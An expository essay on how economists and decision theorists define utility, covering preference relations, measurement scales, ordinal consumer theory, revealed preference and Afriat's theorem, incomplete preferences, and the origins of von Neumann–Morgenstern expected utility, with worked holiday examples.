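# The meanings of utility in economics, decision theory and optimisation

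## Preferences, numerical representations and scales

Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers use "utility" for a number assigned to something a person might choose or receive, but they do not all mean the same number. For some it records where an option stands in a person's ranking, while for others it measures how well the person's life goes. Engineers and computer scientists sometimes use the word more loosely for whatever quantity they have built a program to maximise. Because these uses share a good deal of mathematics, people easily apply a conclusion from one to another where it does not hold.

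In plain English, utility means usefulness. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, narrowed it to usefulness of one kind, "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", and treated benefit, pleasure and happiness as the same thing for the purpose. Utility was then a property of objects: a tent has it if the tent tends to make somebody happier. Broome (1999), in *Utility*, an essay that first appeared in 1991, follows the word from there into economics. W. S. Jevons quoted Bentham's definition with approval in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), but later economists let the meaning slide from an object's tendency to produce good to the good it produces. A person's utility became her own good, or her wellbeing. (Bentham took that good to be pleasure, a view one can drop while keeping the word.)

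In its modern technical sense, as defined in Broome's *Lessons from economics*, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so one thing has more utility than another exactly when the person prefers it. A mother who would rather spend her savings on her son than on herself gets more utility, in this sense, from spending them on him, whether or not it makes her better off. Broome would drop the older sense of utility, since the words "good" and "wellbeing" already express it, and suspects that the double meaning has encouraged economists to assume that whatever people prefer is better for them.

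The technical definition of utility also starts with preferences and derives the numbers from them, which reverses the earlier approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists before the twentieth century largely started with quantities of pleasure and derived preferences from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should only make comparisons of more and less.

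### Preferences as a record of comparisons

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she says whether she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable, but not how strong any preference is. A preference relation encodes all her answers in statements of the form "x is at least as good as y", written x ≽ y. She prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent between them if both hold.

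A person choosing between a week in the mountains, a week at a lake and a week at home might prefer the mountains to the lake, the lake to home, and the mountains to home. Her preference relation consists of those three comparisons, plus the trivial fact that each holiday is at least as good as itself. The relation would be the same whether she preferred the mountains strongly or only slightly.

The discussion below relies mainly on two conditions. A preference relation is complete if, for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if, whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z, also x ≽ z. Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the name "preference relation" for relations that meet both conditions. The looser usage, which allows a preference relation to fail either one, makes it easier to see what each condition contributes.

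Completeness requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to find them equally good, so it excludes people who have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Some such gaps close when the person reflects or learns more, but others may have no answer. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is simply what a person would choose when she has to choose something, but it is open to doubt if, as most philosophers hold, a preference is her judgement about which option is better. *Decision Theory*, another of the encyclopedia's entries, makes this point.

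It is easy to get people to violate transitivity, even though it looks like a safer assumption and people whose answers violate it tend to be embarrassed and revise them. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. Of about 1,300 responses by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent violated it in six of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of the participants violated it in one triple that included two descriptions of the same weekend in Paris, with the details in a different order. Almost everyone called those two packages equally desirable, but some people ranked them differently against the third. The questionnaire's designers describe it as long and exhausting, so the figures are poor evidence of how someone would rank three holidays she had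 thought about, but better evidence that stated preferences change with the wording.

Tiredness does not explain every counterexample. Suppose a person who takes her coffee black is offered a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. However carefully she tastes them, she cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

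The best-known argument that a rational person's preferences must be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she favours. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument needs two assumptions, which a critic can reject. One is that she ranks combinations of stamps and money, and the other is that some positive sum is always worth paying for the next swap, however many she has already made. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from measurement instead. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with a number, and Davidson thought the same applied to "preferred to".

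### From a ranking to numbers

A function u represents a preference relation ≽ when it ranks options in the same order as ≽ does, meaning that for all options x and y, x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y).

Preferences must be complete and transitive for a numerical function to represent them. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so no such function exists for a person who leaves some pair of options unranked. Nor does one exist for a person whose preferences form a cycle. If she preferred the mountains to the lake, the lake to home, and home to the mountains, the number for the mountains would have to be greater than itself.

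When the set of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient for a numerical representation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* proves this by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Home gets 1, the lake 2 and the mountains 3. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as high as y's. If the person strictly prefers x to y, x's count is higher because it also includes x itself, which y's count does not. Completeness guarantees that every pair can be compared in this way, so the counts match the ranking.

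This is a small representation theorem. Such a theorem proves that preferences meeting certain non-numerical conditions can be represented by numbers of a stated form. The form depends on the conditions. The coffee drinker's preferences have no ordinary representation, but they may have one in which she prefers x to y only when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold. Infinite sets of options require a further condition, which a theorem of Gérard Debreu's provides. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives more informative numbers from preferences among gambles. These theorems don't imply that a person consults the function when she decides. Osborne and Rubinstein claim only that her preferences could be derived from it.

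The counting rule is also only one of many. Rizza (2025) describes another in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*. The first item gets any positive fraction or whole number r. The second gets r + ½ if the person prefers it to the first, and r/2 if she does not. An item that falls between the two gets their average. If home is assigned first, with r = 1, the mountains get 1.5 and the lake 1.25. If the mountains are assigned first, with r = 1, home gets 0.5 and the lake 0.75. The lake's utility is 2 under the counting rule and 1.25 or 0.75 under this one, although the person's preferences are the same.

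With the numbers listed in the order home, lake, mountains, the assignments (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 300) represent her ranking equally well. The step from lake to mountains is the same size as the step from home to lake in the first assignment, but 298 times as large in the second. Her answers give no reason to prefer either assignment. In general, if u represents a preference relation, so does any increasing transformation of u, meaning any rule that always gives a larger result for a larger number.

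Averages also depend on which numbers we assign, even when the order stays the same. If home, the lake and the mountains have the numbers (1, 2, 3), the average for home and the mountains is 2, the same as the number for the lake. With (1, 2, 300), the average is 150.5. A coin toss between home and the mountains would look exactly as good as the lake on the first assignment and much better on the second. Hence, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues, ranking gambles by their average utility requires numbers that represent more than an order.

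### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much more the numbers tell us depends on the type of scale, and the standard classification of scales comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began studying whether human sensation could be measured in 1932 and ended in 1940 without agreement. To resolve the dispute, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by which transformations of the numbers leave the scale able to serve all the same purposes.

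| Scale | Permitted transformations | What keeps its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing transformation | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Order and ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Order, ratios of differences and ratios of the numbers themselves | Length |

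Length is the easy case because only the unit is a matter of convention. A pencil of 19 centimetres is 7.48 inches long, and an arm four times as long as the pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different units. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 is 68. The higher temperature is twice the lower in Celsius but 1.36 times the lower in Fahrenheit, so whether it counts as "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit these rises are 36 and 18 degrees, which is also two to one.

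The same arithmetic applies to utility. Suppose that some procedure had placed the three holidays on an interval scale, with home at 1, the lake at 2 and the mountains at 4. (The ranking alone could not fix these numbers.) These numbers do not show that the mountains have twice the utility of the lake, because the ratio changes with the scale. Multiplying everything by 10 and adding 80 is a permitted change, and it gives 90, 100 and 120, where the mountains have only 1.2 times the lake's number. The gap between the mountains and the lake is still twice the gap between the lake and home (20 against 10). In general, if u′ = au + b with a positive, b drops out of every difference and a cancels when one difference is divided by another, whereas b remains in the ratio u′(x)/u′(y) unless it is zero.

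Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its numbers has meaning. They call it cardinal, as Broome defines the term, when ratios of differences also have meaning and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Usage varies, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also counts ratio scales as cardinal. A positive affine transformation turns one cardinal utility function into another by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant.

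The scale type depends on the procedure used to assign the numbers and can't be determined from the numbers alone. Calendar dates form an interval scale, but Stevens points out that periods of time form a ratio scale, and that temperature probably does too when physicists measure it from absolute zero. So a claim that utility is cardinal needs a procedure to support it, and what we can infer about a person from "twice the difference" in utility depends on that procedure.

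### Four questions for any notion of utility

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, name two fundamental problems for any theory of this kind. The existence problem is to find conditions under which a numerical representation is available at all; the uniqueness problem is to find how far the representation is fixed, which amounts to finding its scale type. Both presuppose that we know what is receiving the numbers and what the numbers are meant to reproduce. That makes four questions to put to anything that goes by the name of utility:

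1. What is its domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers?
2. What does it represent, if it represents anything?
3. Which transformations of its numbers leave it equivalent?
4. What must one assume for it to exist?

In the example of the person with three holidays, the domain is the three holidays, with no gambles between them and no combinations such as half a week of each. The function represents her ranking, and any increasing transformation of it represents the same ranking, so the lake can have any number between the other two. The function exists only if her preferences are complete and transitive.

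## Utility in consumer theory: a ranking written as numbers

A person who ranks three holidays can have only one of them, but consumers mostly choose mixtures, such as a few days at a lake and a few in the mountains. Economists call such a list of quantities a bundle, and in consumer theory the domain of a utility function is the set of all bundles. Prices and income limit which bundles a person can afford, and the theory is meant to explain which of these she buys.

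English-speaking economists of the early twentieth century mostly knew this theory in Alfred Marshall's version, which Hicks (1946) summarises and then criticises in *Value and Capital*. Marshall's consumer gets a quantity of utility from each good, and each further unit adds less than the one before. She divides her income to maximise her total utility. If one more euro spent on the lake would add more utility than the last euro spent on the mountains, she gains by moving a euro from the mountains to the lake. At the best division, the goods' marginal utilities (the utility that a small extra amount of each adds) are proportional to their prices. Hicks accepted this conclusion but complained that Marshall never explained what this utility was, or why it should grow ever more slowly.

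### From satisfaction to indifference curves

Francis Edgeworth had already drawn curves through all the bundles of two goods that give the same total utility. These indifference curves are like contour lines on the map of a hill, with utility as the height. Edgeworth took the heights as known and derived the contours. From 1898 Vilfredo Pareto worked in the opposite direction, as Mornati (2020) recounts in *Vilfredo Pareto*. To draw an indifference curve, Pareto only needed a person to say which combinations were the same to him, not why. He imagined a book in which each page lists the combinations on one curve, with the pages numbered in order of preference. The numbers only have to keep the pages in order. Obstacles such as prices determine which pages a person can reach, and he stops at the best of them.

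Hicks shows that the order is enough to determine what people buy. The bundles that cost exactly a person's income form a straight line on the map, and her best choice is the point where that line touches the highest curve it reaches. That point stays the same if the curves are given new numbers in the same order.

Pareto did not follow this through. According to Lenfant, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, he went on using diminishing marginal utility, which depends on the choice of numbers, and he supposed that people could compare one change of bundle with another. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, set out to finish the job by going through demand theory concept by concept and discarding whatever needed a measured utility. (Eugen Slutsky had published much of the resulting theory in an Italian journal in 1915,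 but Hicks saw that article only when his own work was well advanced.)

Their main replacement was the marginal rate of substitution. Between lake days and mountain days, it is the amount of mountain time that would just compensate a person for losing a small amount of lake time, per unit lost. On the map it is the slope of the indifference curve. It equals the marginal utility of lake days divided by that of mountain days, whichever utility function one uses, because replacing u with an increasing transformation v = f(u) multiplies both marginal utilities by f′(u), which cancels in the ratio.

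Hicks defended the change with Occam's razor. He argued that a quantity of utility was unnecessary for explaining what happens in markets, and that unnecessary entities in a theory tend to obscure the view. He also wanted an economics that people who were not utilitarians could use. Hicks and Allen hoped that a "general logic of choice" would extend to the economics of the state and to risk, where the old assumptions had been a hindrance.

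They overstated Pareto's result when they said it showed that utility is immeasurable. Pareto showed that choices among bundles cannot single out one utility function from all those that rank the bundles in the same order. Satisfaction might still be measurable in another way, and Hicks conceded in *Value and Capital* that the argument does not count against this.

### When a ranking of bundles has a utility function

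Pareto assumed that indifference curves could be numbered in order of preference. This needs proof when there are infinitely many curves. Three holidays can be numbered by counting, for each one, how many of the holidays it is at least as good as. This method doesn't work for bundles of goods, because most bundles are at least as good as infinitely many others.

Gérard Debreu supplied the missing condition, continuity, in 1954. A preference relation is continuous if, whenever a person strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y, she still does after any small enough changes to the two bundles. Debreu proved that every complete, transitive and continuous preference relation over bundles has a continuous utility function.

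The proof is short if preferences are also monotone, meaning that a bundle with at least as much of every good is at least as good, and one with more of every good is better. With two goods, the proof uses the diagonal, which is the set of bundles (t, t) with equal amounts of both.

1. Take any bundle x. It is at least as good as (0, 0), and (t, t) is at least as good as x once t is as large as the larger of the two quantities in x.
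2. By completeness, every point on the diagonal is at least as good as x, or x is at least as good as it. By continuity, both of these sets of points include their endpoints. Two such sets cannot cover the whole diagonal without sharing a point, so some (t, t) is exactly as good as x.
3. There is only one such point, because any point further up the diagonal is better. Let u(x) be its t.
4. For two bundles x and y, transitivity lets us compare their equivalents on the diagonal instead, and the equivalent with the larger t is better. So x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

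The function is continuous because preferences are. The bundles with utility of at least t are exactly those at least as good as (t, t), and continuity of preference means that this set includes its boundary. The same holds for the bundles with utility of at most t.

As with the three holidays, only the order of these numbers has meaning.

Continuity excludes some preferences that are easy to describe. Suppose a person always prefers the package with more time in the mountains, however slight the difference, and considers lake time only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words this way. They are complete and transitive but not continuous. She prefers one mountain day with one lake day to one mountain day alone, but adding any mountain time to the package without lake time, even a thousandth of a second, reverses her preference.

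No utility function represents her preferences, not even a discontinuous one. Write (m, l) for m days in the mountains and l at the lake, and suppose that some function u did represent them. For every m she prefers (m, 1) to (m, 0), so u(m, 1) is greater than u(m, 0), and we can pick a rational number r(m) between the two. If m′ is greater than m, she prefers (m′, 0) to (m, 1), which gives

r(m) < u(m, 1) < u(m′, 0) < r(m′).

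Every possible length of mountain time therefore has a different rational number. The rational numbers can be listed in a sequence, so the lengths could be too. But Georg Cantor proved that no sequence contains all the real numbers in an interval, so u cannot exist.

The problem comes from treating mountain time as continuous. If mountain days come only in whole numbers, m + l/(1 + l) represents the same ranking. The fraction is always below 1, so no amount of lake time makes up for a lost mountain day.

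### One demand problem, three utility functions

Suppose a person has 12 to spend, in hundreds of euros. A lake day costs 1 and a mountain day 2, and she can buy fractions of a day. Let x be her lake days and y her mountain days, and suppose that √(xy) represents her preferences over packages with some of each. (This happens to be the function that Debreu's diagonal produces, since √(t·t) = t.)

The marginal utility of lake days is ½√(y/x) and that of mountain days is ½√(x/y). Their ratio, the marginal rate of substitution, is y/x. At the best affordable package this equals the price ratio, 1/2, so she buys twice as many lake days as mountain days. Since x + 2y = 12, she buys six lake days and three mountain days.

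The functions ln x + ln y and x²y² give the same answer as √(xy). The first is twice the logarithm of √(xy) and the second is its fourth power, so both are increasing transformations of it.

| Utility function | Utility of (6, 3) | Marginal utility of lake days | Marginal rate of substitution | Added by a seventh lake day | Added by an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) | 4.24 | ½√(y/x) | y/x | 0.34 | 0.32 |
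| ln x + ln y | 2.89 | 1/x | y/x | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| x²y² | 324 | 2xy² | y/x | 117 | 135 |

The marginal utility of lake days falls under √(xy) and ln x + ln y but rises under x²y², although the person's preferences and purchases are the same in all three cases. "Diminishing marginal utility" therefore describes only the formula, not the person, unless something besides her ranking of bundles fixes the scale. This could be a comparison of preference differences or a reason to require that total utility be a sum of separate utilities for each good.

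Diminishing marginal rates of substitution, by contrast, are a property of the ranking. Her indifference curve through (6, 3) contains every package with xy = 18. At (3, 6) she would give up mountain time at a rate of two days per lake day. The rate falls to half a day at (6, 3) and two ninths of a day at (9, 2). All three functions give the same rates.

Diminishing marginal utility and a diminishing rate of substitution can each occur without the other. Under x²y², marginal utility rises while the rate of substitution diminishes. Marginal utility can also diminish while the rate of substitution does not, in what Hicks called "a very queer case", when more of one good greatly reduces the marginal utility of the other. An example, for small quantities, is the function 10x + 10y − ½x² − ½y² − 2xy. Each good's marginal utility falls as its own quantity grows, but the mixture (1, 1) has a utility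 of 17 while (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have 18, so someone with these preferences would rather have either extreme than the mixture.

Hicks defended the assumption that the rate of substitution diminishes by observing that people settle on purchases. If the rate were increasing where the budget line touches an indifference curve, the consumer could reach a higher curve by moving along the line in either direction, so she would not stay where she was. This argument supports the assumption only at points where people settle. To derive general laws of demand, Hicks had to assume that the rate also diminishes at the points in between.

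The older definition of complementary goods also depended on the choice of utility numbers. Edgeworth and Pareto called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers it. By that test, lake days and mountain days are complementary under √(xy), unrelated under ln x + ln y, and competitive under −1/(xy), although all three functions give the same ranking. Hicks and Allen redefined the term by how a person substitutes among at least three goods when one becomes cheaper.

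Demand theory lost little of its predictive content in the process. When the price of a good falls, Hicks and Allen separated two effects: the consumer can afford more of everything, and the good has become cheap relative to others. If she spends a share k of her income on the good, then

price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution.

The income elasticity is the percentage change in her purchases when income rises by 1%, and the price elasticity is the percentage increase in her purchases when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of substitution describes how readily she exchanges the good for others along an indifference curve. In the holiday problem k is one half and both elasticities on the right are 1, so a 1% fall in the price of lake days makes her buy 1% more of them. The formula, which doesn't require a measured utility, also covers the case, which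 Marshall credited to Robert Giffen, of poor households that buy less bread when bread gets cheaper. Bread takes up much of their income and has few close substitutes, and they replace it with better food as they grow richer, so a negative income term outweighs the positive substitution term.

### Revealed preference

Economists usually have records of what a consumer bought and at what prices, but seldom have her indifference map. In *Economica* in 1938, Paul Samuelson objected that even the theory of indifference curves showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and asked whether there was any reason to believe its assumption about rates of substitution other than that it led to plausible demand. He proposed starting with purchases instead. If a person buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, she reveals a preference for the one she bought.

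Historians disagree about what Samuelson intended. Many present him as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility, but Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that he was defending ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson completed the revealed preference programme and that his contributions to it fit together. Whatever he intended, later mathematics showed that purchases are consistent exactly when a utility function can represent them, so it did not rid economics of utility.

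Two purchases can be enough to refute the hypothesis that a person maximises a fixed utility function. Suppose she has 12 to spend in each of two summers:

| | Price of a lake day | Price of a mountain day | Lake days bought | Mountain days bought | Cost of the other summer's package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Second summer | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

In the first summer she could have bought (5, 2) and had 3 left over, enough for one more day of each kind. She chose (2, 5) over (6, 3), so if more of both is better, she must prefer (2, 5) to (5, 2). In the second summer she chose (5, 2) when she could have bought (2, 5) plus another day of each, so by the same reasoning she must prefer (5, 2) to (2, 5). No utility function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give each package a higher number than the other.

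The test depends on the assumption that more is better, because a person who was indifferent between all packages could buy anything without inconsistency. Her budgets must also allow for a contradiction. If she could afford everything in one summer that she could in the other, and more, no two purchases that used up her money could contradict each other. Passing the test can therefore show little when incomes rise steadily.

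Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference forbids direct reversals of this kind. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains, in which a person reveals a preference for a over b, b over c, and c over a. The version now in general use is the generalised axiom. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out this axiom and its history. Bundle a is revealed preferred to bundle b if a chain of purchases leads from a to b, where each bundle was bought when the next one in the chain cost no more. The generalised axiom requires that a person who has revealed such a preference never buys b when a is strictly cheaper.

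Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom, there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function under which every purchase was the best the person could afford. (A function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always gets at least the corresponding average of their utilities.) If the purchases violate the axiom, no utility function fits them except trivial ones, such as a function that gives every bundle the same utility.

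Afriat's method gives each purchase t a utility v_t and a positive number λ_t, which works like the utility of an extra unit of money. Let x_t be the bundle bought and p_t the prices at the time, and write p_t·(x − x_t) for the extra cost of bundle x compared with x_t at those prices. The numbers have to satisfy

v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values v_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t). A bundle that she could have afforded when she bought x_t has an extra cost of zero or less, so its utility is at most v_t, and x_t was indeed a best choice.

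Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, work through a case with three purchases. A consumer buys (4, 1) at prices 1 and 2, (2, 2) at prices 2 and 2, and (2, 1) at prices 2 and 1. Utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 satisfy the inequalities, with 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 as the values of λ. Substituting them gives the utility function

u(x, y) = the smallest of (x + 2y)/8, (x + y − 3)/2 and (2x + y − 5)/2.

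Any purchases that fit some utility function at ordinary prices also fit a concave one, even though the axiom doesn't mention concavity. Polisson and Renou trace this to the freedom to renumber. Because only the order of the utilities matters, one can always choose them so that the gains shrink fast enough towards the top. That freedom disappears when the utilities have to rank gambles by their averages, and data on choices under risk can contradict concavity. When an economist fits Afriat's function to a shopper's receipts, the result lacks rising marginal utility because of how the function is constructed, which is no evidence about how much she enjoys the last unit. Samuelson made a related point about indifference curves that bend the wrong way. He described such points as "shrouded in eternal darkness" because consumers facing fixed prices never settle at them.

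Actual purchases often violate the axiom, and *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) compares several measures of how severe the violations are. Afriat's index is the fraction of the budget that a consumer wastes. In the two-summers example it is a quarter, since she could have bought the other package for 9 out of her budget of 12. Another index is the number of purchases that we must discard to make the rest consistent, which is one in this example.

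A person can violate the test without choosing foolishly. The test assumes that preferences stay the same, but a person may have come to like lakes better by the second summer. It also assumes a single chooser. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household data are often inconsistent with the model of a family with one set of preferences, and that economists have turned to models in which the members bargain. In those models, each person can have a utility function even though the household has none.

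### When preferences are incomplete

Revealed preference also treats every purchase as evidence of a preference. But a person who cannot compare a holiday in the mountains with one at the lake still has to choose. If she picks the mountains this year and the lake next year, an observer may record a reversal of preference even though she never preferred either.

Suppose she prefers both the mountains and the lake to home but has no view on which of them is better. No single function represents these preferences, because it would have to assign one of the two a higher number or give them equal numbers, which would mean she was indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding a free breakfast at the lake would make her prefer the lake, whereas someone who can't compare the two may still be unable to compare them after the breakfast is added.

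A family of functions can represent her preferences exactly, including the missing ranking between the mountains and the lake. One function gives the mountains 3, the lake 2 and home 1, and another gives the mountains 2, the lake 3 and home 1. One option counts as at least as good as another only when both functions give it at least as high a number.

Families of this kind exist for any transitive preferences in which every option is at least as good as itself. For each option z, take the function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity ensures that none of these functions gives x a lower number than y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for z = y gives y a 1 and x a 0. Even lexicographic preferences have such a family, although no single function represents them. The harder mathematical work has been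 finding families that are small or whose members are continuous.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) proposes replacing the real numbers with a structure built from the preferences themselves. Its elements are lists of options with whole-number counts, which can be negative. The list "lake minus home" stands for swapping home for the lake. Adding it to "mountains minus lake" gives "mountains minus home", because the lake cancels. A swap is favourable if the person likes the new option at least as much as the old. Any sum of favourable swaps is also favourable. Aryal then treats two lists as equal when favourable swaps lead from each to the other. The result, which he calls the ledger group, is a partially ordered group, meaning that one can add and subtract its elements and compare some but not necessarily all of them.

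The ledger group is universal. If an assignment of values to the options never gives a less preferred option a higher value, it extends in exactly one way to a map on the whole group that respects addition and never gives a favourable swap a negative value. The values can be real numbers or elements of any other ordered group. In this sense each utility function is a projection of the group, and two functions that rank the options in the same order can give the same swap different values.

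Aryal proves that, for a finite set of options, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every projection ranks it at least as high. This yields the whole family of functions at once and turns questions about incomplete preferences into systems of linear inequalities that a computer can solve.

Some of Aryal's wider claims need correcting. A projection need not be a representation, because it only has to avoid contradicting the ranking, and a function that gives every option the same number does that. Even when preferences are complete, the family can contain more than one function and its multiples, contrary to what he suggests. For three ranked holidays, it still contains every increasing set of numbers. Lexicographic preferences on the plane have no utility functions, though Aryal describes them as having discontinuous ones. Cyclic preferences lose their content when they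 enter the group, because going round the cycle makes each swap and its reverse favourable, and the construction then merges all the options in the cycle.

He presents the group as adding cardinal content to a ranking because it allows one swap to be subtracted from another. For the person who ranks the mountains above the lake and the lake above home, the group contains the step from lake to mountains minus the step from home to lake. But it does not order this difference relative to zero, so it leaves open which step is larger.

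## Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility: numbers whose average ranks gambles

A ranking of home, the lake and the mountains doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. Choices between gambles can put numbers on those gaps, although people dispute what the numbers measure. The method is to find utilities for the outcomes whose probability-weighted average ranks gambles as the person does. The idea of averaging utilities began with a puzzle about tossing a coin, about two centuries before the theorem that now supports it.

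### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg game

The mathematicians who founded probability theory in the seventeenth century priced a gamble at its average payout. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* gives an example from Christiaan Huygens, who valued an equal chance of three or seven shillings at five shillings. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli found a game for which this rule gives an absurd price, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified it to what people now call the St Petersburg game. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets 1 ducat if this takes one toss, and the prize doubles with each extra toss.

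Heads first comes up on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats. Every possible length of the game therefore adds half a ducat to the average:

½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + … = ∞

Under the old rule, a player should pay any price to play once, even though she has a three in four chance of winning no more than 2 ducats. Nicolaus thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats.

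His cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738. The paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), begins with a poor man who holds a ticket with equal chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man to buy it at that price. So the value of a gamble depends on how much the money benefits the person who gets it, and he called this benefit utility. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the person's existing wealth. If x is wealth and y is utility, then dy = b dx/x for some constant b, so utility grows as the logarithm of wealth.

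For a player who owns nothing else, the average logarithm of the prize is

½ ln 1 + ¼ ln 2 + ⅛ ln 4 + … = ln 2 × (1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) = ln 2,

because the series in brackets adds up to 1. The game is worth exactly 2 ducats to her. By Bernoulli's reckoning it is worth about 3 ducats to someone who already has ten, and about 6 to someone who has a thousand. Cramer had reached a similar answer ten years earlier with the square root of the prize in place of the logarithm, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats.

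The logarithm solves the problem only for this list of prizes. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). If the prize for toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its logarithm is 2ⁿ, and every toss adds 1 to the average.

Bernoulli also gave no argument for averaging. He gave reasons for thinking that extra money adds less utility the more a person has, but he introduced the average as a "fundamental rule". According to Moscati, most economists accepted the rule between the 1870s and the 1910s, though with reservations. The ordinal theory of utility then removed the rule's basis, because in that theory only the order of the numbers has meaning, and an average depends on more than their order. By the early 1940s, few economists still supported the rule.

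### Four conditions on preferences between lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived the rule in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They began with a person's preferences between lotteries and derived the utilities and the averaging from them. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. The notation pA + (1 − p)B means the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B can be outcomes or further lotteries. A guaranteed holiday is a lottery with one outcome. The utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes, but the averages of those numbers must rank all lotteries as the person does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such a function exists if the person's preferences meet four conditions.

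Completeness requires the person to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. This is a much stronger requirement than ranking three holidays, because infinitely many lotteries can be formed from them. Suppose she would give up the lake for a 90% chance of the mountains and home otherwise, but not for a 70% chance, and has no view about the chances in between. Her preferences are then incomplete, even though she can rank the three holidays.

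Transitivity is the same condition as before, applied to lotteries. If she prefers a 90% chance of the mountains to the lake, and the lake to a coin toss between the mountains and home, then she prefers the 90% chance to the coin toss.

Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C. For her, some lottery between the mountains and home has to be exactly as good as the lake. The condition fails for someone who likes the mountains best but would choose the lake over any lottery that carries any risk of staying at home. That attitude may seem reasonable when the worst outcome is death, and many people say they would not accept any chance of death to gain $10. *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a very small risk that a car kills them.

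Independence is the condition that, for any lottery C and any probability p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose she prefers the mountains to the lake and is choosing between two plans that depend on the throw of a die. Under both plans, she stays at home on a six. On any other number, she goes to the mountains under one plan and to the lake under the other. Independence requires her to prefer the mountain plan, because the plans differ only in the cases where she travels. Preferences over bundles of goods need not satisfy a similar condition, since a few days at the lake might make her enjoy the mountains more. In a lottery she gets only one of the outcomes, so having one cannot make her enjoy another more. People nevertheless violate independence, most famously in choices that Maurice Allais devised.

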